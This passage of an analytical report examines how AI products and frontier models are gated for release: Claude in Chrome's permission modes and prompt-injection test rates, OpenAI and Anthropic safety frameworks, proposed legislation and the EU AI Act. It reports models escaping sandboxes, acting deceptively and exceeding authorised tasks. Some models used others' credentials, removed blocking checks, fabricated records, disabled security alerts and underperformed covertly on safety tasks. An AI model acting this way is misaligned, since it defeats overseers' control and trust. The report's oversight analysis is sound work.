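| Company administrators | No controls; the pilot was for individual subscribers | Can switch the extension off and restrict it to approved sites |

The evidence is clearest for the change to ordinary actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that users can now choose from. In the manual mode, Claude asks before each action or, in the older side panel, asks the user to approve a plan. In the automatic mode, separate software compares each action with the user's request and blocks anything that looks unsafe. If it keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step. In the third mode, "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic tells customers to use this mode only when they completely trust everything involved in the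 task, which is hard on the open web.

In every mode, Claude is supposed to get explicit permission before it permanently deletes anything, enters potentially sensitive information, grants authorisations or changes permission settings. The deletion rule covers the mailbox attack from the pilot.

The change for financial sites is harder to justify. A successful attack would probably do the most damage there, so this change needed its own evidence more than any other relaxation did. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now says Claude needs only permission to use these sites, but gives no date or evidence for the change. The same guide strongly advises customers not to use Claude to manage financial accounts, and Anthropic's troubleshooting page still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that may be blocked by default.

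The rules on buying also conflict, which matters to customers who leave Claude unattended on a shopping site. The permissions guide prohibits purchases whatever the user's settings, but in August 2026 Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* told customers that Claude would ask before making one.

It is also unclear which of these limits are enforced by software. Software can reliably stop an agent from opening a listed address, but it can't recognise every purchase, because a button marked "Continue" may complete one. The permissions guide's list of prohibited actions includes carrying out instructions from emails or web content. A successful prompt injection makes the agent do exactly that, so this entry describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave but can't guarantee it.

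Administrators have firmer controls. They can restrict Claude to approved sites or block specific ones, and some Enterprise customers can grant the extension to particular roles. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of approved sites and a small group of employees. If staff need Claude only for two supplier portals, the company can approve just those two, which leaves a hijacked agent few places to send stolen data.

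For Enterprise customers, however, the default changed. In August 2026 the extension was off until an administrator enabled it. By November it was on unless an administrator had already disabled it, except at organisations that have enabled settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic's guide for administrators doesn't explain the change. Under the new default, an administrator who never opens the settings page has in effect permitted a browser agent.

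### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI released its own browser agent, Operator, to some paying US customers in January 2025. Its launch rules relied more on the user's presence. Operator declined tasks such as bank transfers and decisions about job applications, and it asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email. On particularly sensitive sites, including email and financial services, it required the user to watch it work.

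ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator that summer, kept the same combination of refusals, confirmations and active watching. OpenAI added some technical limits when it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. The browser's agent could not run code, download files or install extensions, and users could have it work while logged out of their accounts.

Requiring someone to watch gives them a chance to stop an agent that starts forwarding emails, though they may not pay attention. Anthropic's automatic mode gives up some of that protection so that people can do something else meanwhile. The logged-out mode works even if the attack succeeds, because a hijacked agent can't read a mailbox that it isn't logged in to. Anthropic recommends something similar, a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, but the customer has to set it up.

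OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If that is right, organisations will still need to limit what a hijacked agent can reach, however rarely attacks succeed.

### The tests behind general release

Anthropic says three improvements led it to release the extension generally. First, it trains Claude on a library of attacks, which it expands with every new attack that works. Second, detectors called probes scan web content before Claude acts on it and warn Claude of likely injections. Third, the software described above checks actions in the automatic mode.

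According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, none of the attacks in the pilot's test still worked on Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and the action check. Anthropic therefore retired the test and had professional attackers prepare a harder one. According to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026), the new test has 129 scenarios, each attempted ten times against every setup.

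A different test came between these two. The figures for it below come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Published | Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases, 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| April 2026 | Browser test in the Mythos Preview card | Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
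| April 2026 | Same test | Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| April 2026 | Same test | Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |
| August 2026 | 129 scenarios, ten attempts each | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Same test | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Rates from different tests are not comparable. The April test was different, so the rates do not mean that Opus 4.6 was four times easier to fool than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The August 2026 rates also count only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the page that contains the attack.

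Within the August 2026 test, the improvement is large. With the probes and the action check, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks succeeded, which would be about four of 1,290 attempts if all of them reached the model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated them all low-severity. Its safety guide also gives a rate of under 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work.

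Later models have mostly been as resistant to prompt injection as earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every published prompt-injection test, though it also finds the model more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. In coding and computer use, Haiku 5.5, the budget model, largely matched Anthropic's best models against attackers who adapted their methods. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a test from the security firm Gray Swan, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of the remaining weakness is in operating graphical screens. Browser agents do similar work, so a customer who picks the cheapest model for browsing may be accepting more risk.

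### What a low attack rate can justify

The best reason for caution is that Opus 4.5 with probes scored 0% on the pilot's test when Anthropic reran it in 2026, but 16.7% on the new test. The large difference comes mainly from better attacks in the new test. Opus 4.5 with probes was the strongest protection Anthropic had in November 2025, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. A month later, it opened the extension to everyone on a paid plan.

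Anthropic could not have used the new test in 2025, because the test's attackers wrote their attacks against Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026. But criminals could have developed their own attacks before then. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 16.7% figure, since it could have reported a perfect score on the old test.

The zero scores from August 2026 may have the same weakness. Attacks written to fool Opus 4.7 may fail against Opus 5 because they suit the older model, and an attacker who spent a month working against Opus 5 with all its safeguards might find others that succeed. Anthropic also trains new models on attacks that worked against earlier ones. If that training included any attacks from the test, later scores would partly measure how well Claude recognises familiar attacks. A stronger test would give skilled attackers the complete current product, let them revise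 each attack after seeing it fail, and report how long they needed. Anthropic says outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the new action check, but its release post gives no separate success rate for them.

An attacker's persistence can matter as much as skill. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Some targets must therefore be much harder to break than others, and an average hides the easy ones. Opus 5 did far better on a Gray Swan test, with a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts.

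Even if the count of zero is accurate, some attacks could still succeed. The method used for Utah's pilots would put the upper bound on the true success rate at about 0.23% if all 1,290 attempts were independent. But the ten attempts at each scenario are close to repetitions, and counting only the 129 scenarios raises the upper bound to about 2.3%. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the tests left out.

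The number of successful attacks also depends on how many attacks the agents meet. If a million customers' agents each met ten attacks a year, 8,000 attacks would work at a success rate of 0.08%, compared with 1.12 million at the pilot's 11.2%. That would be a large improvement, but 8,000 is still not a small number. The figure of ten attacks is invented, and the real one could be far lower. Anthropic had a year of use to draw on, but its general-release post doesn't report how many attacks customers met or how many succeeded.

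Successful attacks may also come in clusters, because many customers share one model and its safeguards. A malicious page that works against one copy has a good chance of working against many others before Anthropic finds and blocks the attack.

Anthropic calls prompt injection a "moving target", acknowledges that the risk is not zero and tells customers to watch Claude closely when it handles money, messages or important files. In its safety guide, it also holds them responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. Holding them responsible is less persuasive when they can't test the defences themselves and the default setting encourages them to stop watching.

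Anthropic's announcements of the pilot and of general release give no numerical pass mark. Its condition, "much closer to zero", could mean 5% or 0.1%, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the expansions of September, November and December 2025 met it. A number alone would not have been enough, because the protection available in November 2025 scored 0% on the old test and would have met any pass mark set for that test. Anthropic would also have had to commit to a kind of attacker, for example by requiring that a professional team with two weeks and full access to the product must not find a repeatable way to steal data.

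The severity of a successful attack should count too, because the published rate gives equal weight to an attack that opens an irrelevant page and one that forwards a mailbox. The August results seem good enough to let Claude collect invoices from supplier portals without asking about every click. They are much weaker support for giving it access to financial sites, where one successful attack could be expensive and hard to reverse.

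A vendor has an advantage over a customer deciding alone because it can see attacks across many accounts and change the default for all of them at once. Anthropic could, as Utah does in some of its pilots, name in advance the kind of incident that would return every customer to manual approval until the company had found the cause.

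## OpenAI and Anthropic: decisions about new models and their use inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have to decide whether to release each new model, as Anthropic did with the models behind its browser agent before it could sell the agent. Because their own staff often use a model before customers can, they first have to decide whether to allow that internal use. Both decisions have to take account of everything the model might do for anyone with access to it. Whether an agent built on the model may watch a training run overnight is a narrower decision that depends on the task.

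A laboratory's decision about a model settles few of the narrower decisions about which tasks it may perform. A model that is useless to someone building a weapon may still get the invented shop's refunds wrong. It may also draft the shop's replies well even if a hacker could use it to do harm.

### Thresholds for a whole model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written frameworks built from if-then commitments, a term Karnofsky (2024) uses in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Under such a commitment, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards before going further.

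The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such a model could do damage during testing, before a rule that applied only at release took effect.

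A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Leadership therefore has much the same conflict of interest as the shop's head of customer service.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, also requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Under the 2024 version, which Anthropic has since revised, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that such policies tend to include conditions for halting development, a schedule of tests, internal and external oversight, and an intention to avoid tests that underestimate the model's capabilities.

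Both companies publish risk reports, and both have a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework also describes practices that go beyond the law, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the Californian law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and another "for real". Two documents are reasonable if the voluntary one is stricter, but a regulator may be able to enforce only the one written for the law.

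Karnofsky defends vague early commitments, arguing that AI risk management is immature and that companies will learn faster by trying rules and revising them. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

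A company can also revise its framework to loosen a commitment that has become hard to keep. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which draws on Fortune's reporting, describes two such changes in the second version of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate. It also left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Holding a model back does achieve less once people can get the same capability elsewhere. But a second model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to get around, and if every laboratory had such a clause, the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them.

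### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models, which included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, escaped their isolated environment. They then broke into a database that held the answers to the test and belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to these versions. A check before release therefore could not have prevented the break-in.

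OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. On 7 August the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. It was sensible to act without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, because a model with such capabilities could do harm during the tests themselves.

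In the week after the restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI's researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) analyses. Use of other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restrictions served their purpose if the other models were safer, but they did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole, which matters to people who hope that such measures will slow AI development.

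OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest abilities in that field. A Critical rating therefore allows release under conditions, much like the conditional category in the shop's table.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

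On 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, during that pause, the company announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a more specific account from The Wall Street Journal, which said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised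 tasks.

Persistence is useful in an agent, but it becomes a problem when the agent meets an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. When a login fails, a persistent agent may look for another way in, such as a colleague's password. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes cases in which models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, or made up replacement records without telling the user. It does not link these cases to GPT-6.1.

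OpenAI does not appear to have published which tests GPT-6.1 failed, its scores or the scores it needed. "Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, but nobody outside can confirm that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) does describe the procedure. A model moves through three stages:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes.
- **Internal deployment:** employees use it for practical work.
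- **External deployment:** customers get access.

The model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. Throughout training, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September it called these an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and admitted that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. GPT-6.1 may therefore have missed a standard that OpenAI was still developing.

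It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI's post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such determinations and the board's committee may oversee them, but not whether either did so in this case.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1, and strengthened its containment in between. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system so that engineers can find the gaps. A "Control Room" can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. These measures mainly protect OpenAI and the outside world during research, while customers depend more on the model's own behaviour and the controls in the product.

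The published tests of GPT-6.2 cover that behaviour. They check whether the model gets round explicit restrictions, misleads users about obstacles, takes destructive or unauthorised actions, obeys unauthorised requests from other agents, or breaks OpenAI's written rules for its models. *How we measure alignment* does not state what scores count as passing.

A pass mark would be hard to choose, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how often these models ignore warnings. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests are therefore more reliable for ranking two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave. If GPT-6.2 scored better than GPT-6.1 on the same tests,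 that would be good evidence that the newer model is safer.

### Which research tasks OpenAI's agents complete

Once a model reaches internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can connect it to the company's code, Slack messages, internal systems and more of the internet. Researchers then choose which tasks to give it. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and more than two-thirds ran at least four agents at once (iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026), which is more than one person can watch closely.

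OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates how often the agents succeed alone. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Rates for particular kinds of work vary much more widely. The last column of the table gives invented examples of errors that a busy researcher might miss.

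| Kind of work | Completed unaided | An error that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | The agent reports a healthy run that is getting worse |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | A confident answer describes an old version of the software |
| Launching training runs | 35% | One wrong setting weakens a run that otherwise looks normal |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | The scoring rewards a shortcut |
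| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | A fault appears only under heavy traffic |

OpenAI explained its method in the September report and updated it in November. Under the September method, an AI agent read records of researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent in the session had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in. In the six months before the September report, this happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

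Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the completion rate a lot. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks had unclear results and the agents completed 46% of the other 70, or about 32. The true rate would be 32% if all the unclear tasks had failed and 62% if they had all succeeded. OpenAI's September report does not give the share of tasks it left out.

An average success rate also changes when people delegate different work. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the table's rates would give an overall success rate of 52%. If researchers then shifted to 80% monitoring, the overall rate would rise to 68% even though the agents had not improved at either task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges such a shift may explain part of the rise since March.

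METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same work. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This compares the two models much more cleanly, but it covers only one task, whose result anyone can measure with a clock.

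The success rate an organisation requires also affects what it would delegate. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's figures, that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks in METR's benchmark, where a computer can score every result. A company that used the benchmark to decide how long an agent could work alone might therefore set the limit far too high.

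Even with an accurate success rate for one kind of work, the decision to delegate it also depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. Suppose a researcher gives an agent four pieces of serving code that would each take three hours to write, and good automated tests let the researcher check each attempt in 15 minutes. At a 25% success rate, the agent completes one of the four on average, so the researcher spends an hour checking and saves three hours of writing. Monitoring has a far higher success rate, but its failures may be harder to catch. If the agent misses a fault during an overnight run, the researcher may find out only after hours of expensive computing have been wasted, and to check the agent's work, the researcher has to watch the run too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished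 can still need substantial correction.

A success rate, like Utah's agreement rates, also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. A user told one of OpenAI's internal agents not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. A success rate might count that run as a success if the agent finished the user's task. OpenAI could reduce such risks by giving an agent that monitors training runs permission to read the measurements and pause a run, but not to change the alerts.

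A model's performance can also depend on how a task is described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks framed as safety research than on similar tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose this.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. They may still use it for work on safety, security and alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the rule on 30 November 2026 and calls it an experiment.

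The rule responds to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Claude already writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If a new model had a hidden flaw and staff immediately used it to write training software, the flaw could affect the next model before anyone discovered it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

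This permission depends on both the model and the purpose. On day three, an Anthropic engineer could ask the new model to look for security holes but not to speed up training. The restriction is probably only a modest burden, because the engineer can still use the previous model for capabilities work. The two kinds of research are hard to separate, though. A better tool for spotting faults in training runs could make the next model both safer and more capable, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself how to classify such work.

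Like Amazon's 90-day reset, the wait ends after a fixed time whatever staff have learned, unless Anthropic names test results that would extend it.

Two other measures do depend on the state of Anthropic's safeguards. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pause doesn't affect existing products, including Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

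Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It accepts that some delay happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has not made its standard for resuming public. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but readers can't tell how secure the company now is without knowing how serious those problems were or how many remain.

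### Proposals for compulsory gates

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would take some of these decisions away from companies, including his own. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers:

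- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
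- A much more capable model could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The power to block training and internal use is the largest change. The Hugging Face break-in involved models that OpenAI had not released in that form, so a regulator who could act only at release would have had no authority over them. Outside testing would matter less in a case like GPT-6.1, where OpenAI itself stopped the release, than in one where a company wanted to go ahead despite poor results.

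Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds, but Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggest a measure for them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their plan, in which companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before any model crossed a shared capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on other tests and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The plan does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

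Governments already influence releases without such a law. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Legislation could at least put the standard in writing, so that companies would know what evidence to provide.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in more detail that rules made for laboratories with large legal teams let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who could shut a laboratory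 down.

The exemption for smaller companies partly answers this concern, because a start-up like Argil would not have to pay for the tests. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to pay once it reached the frontier, and might face thresholds that Anthropic had helped to set. But the plan would let regulators block Anthropic's own models and would leave it liable for harm even if it complied. The danger of capture is a good reason to have an independent agency set the thresholds, but a weaker reason to leave the decisions with the companies, which have an even more direct interest in the outcome.

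Others think the plan does too little. US Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

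Outside evaluators only partly solve the problem of companies judging their own evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help other developers, which is a legitimate concern when the evidence shows how to train a better model.

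That concern does not apply to every result. OpenAI could publish how often GPT-6.1 exceeded its permissions in a test, and the highest rate it would have accepted, without revealing how it built the model. A law could require companies to publish both numbers for every frontier model they release or hold back, and could let an outside evaluator confirm them.

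## The European Union and US agencies: risk classes set by government

The capability thresholds that Amodei, Altman and Brockman propose would apply to a powerful model regardless of its use. The European Union's AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, but it bases most of its requirements on what an AI system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants must be supported by far more evidence than one that books meeting rooms, even if both run on the same model. US federal agencies follow similar rules for their own use of AI.

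### The AI Act's four classes

The Act sorts AI into four classes, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises.

| Class | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, manipulative techniques, emotion recognition at work or school | Nobody may sell or use it, with limited exceptions |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, credit scoring, safety components of medical devices | Evidence and controls before use |
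| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Most other AI | Nothing specific to this class |

Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies that break the prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

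An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The annex lists specific uses within each area, so a system isn't high-risk merely because a school or a police force uses it.

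The invented shop's refund agent is not on the high-risk list. At most, the Act would require the shop to tell customers that they were dealing with an AI. It would not require the shop to collect 299 correct proposals first. Replit's agent, which deleted a live database, would probably fall outside the high-risk class too, because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and losing a sales database usually threatens none of these. An agent outside the high-risk class may therefore still be unsafe to run alone, so a company still needs its own risk tiers, like those at Dayos.

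### Exceptions, and how profiling removes them

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a purpose on the Annex III list if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by making a finished text clearer.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
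- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

All four conditions rest on the idea that such a system doesn't materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade a pupil is applying for performs a procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label is a judgement that will affect how an official reads the file.

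A system loses the exception if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. A tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies could meet the third condition, but it would be high-risk if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether an exception applies. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must document its intended purpose, why that purpose is on the list, which condition the system meets and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, where prospective customers can look up the claim. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified the registration but kept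 both duties.

In this record, the provider argues what the system is for, and doesn't have to support the argument with test results. Providers also have a commercial reason to claim an exception. National authorities can demand the record, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These powers should deter the most obvious abuses if the authorities have enough staff to read the records.

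### What a high-risk system needs before use

The provider of a high-risk system has to do several things before anyone uses it:

- **Risk management:** identify the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance.
- **Technical documentation:** give authorities enough information to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
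- **Human oversight:** design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Conformity assessment:** establish that the system meets all the requirements, which also cover training data, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.
- **Registration:** enter the system in the EU database.

This is a legal evidence gate, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds. Utah sets a minimum agreement rate for Nolla Health's AI, while a provider of recruitment software in Europe chooses its own threshold. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only some biometric systems on the list need an outside assessor. An authority may disagree later, but unlike a company in Utah, the provider doesn't have to wait for an authority to sign off.

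Technical standards should eventually make the requirements more specific, and a system that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026.

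The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The 2026 amendments let them reuse parts of a data protection assessment for this.

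These duties do not apply yet. The amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed and will not move even if the remaining standards are late again.

A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities will eventually have to comply regardless. This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible. But few agents stay unchanged for long, and a new model or set of tools could well count as a significant change.

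### X0PA's recruitment agents

X0PA sells recruitment software with agents that score and rank candidates and explain the ranking. It also has interview agents. People decide whom to shortlist and whom to select in the end, and can override the agents' recommendations, according to the case study IMDA published.

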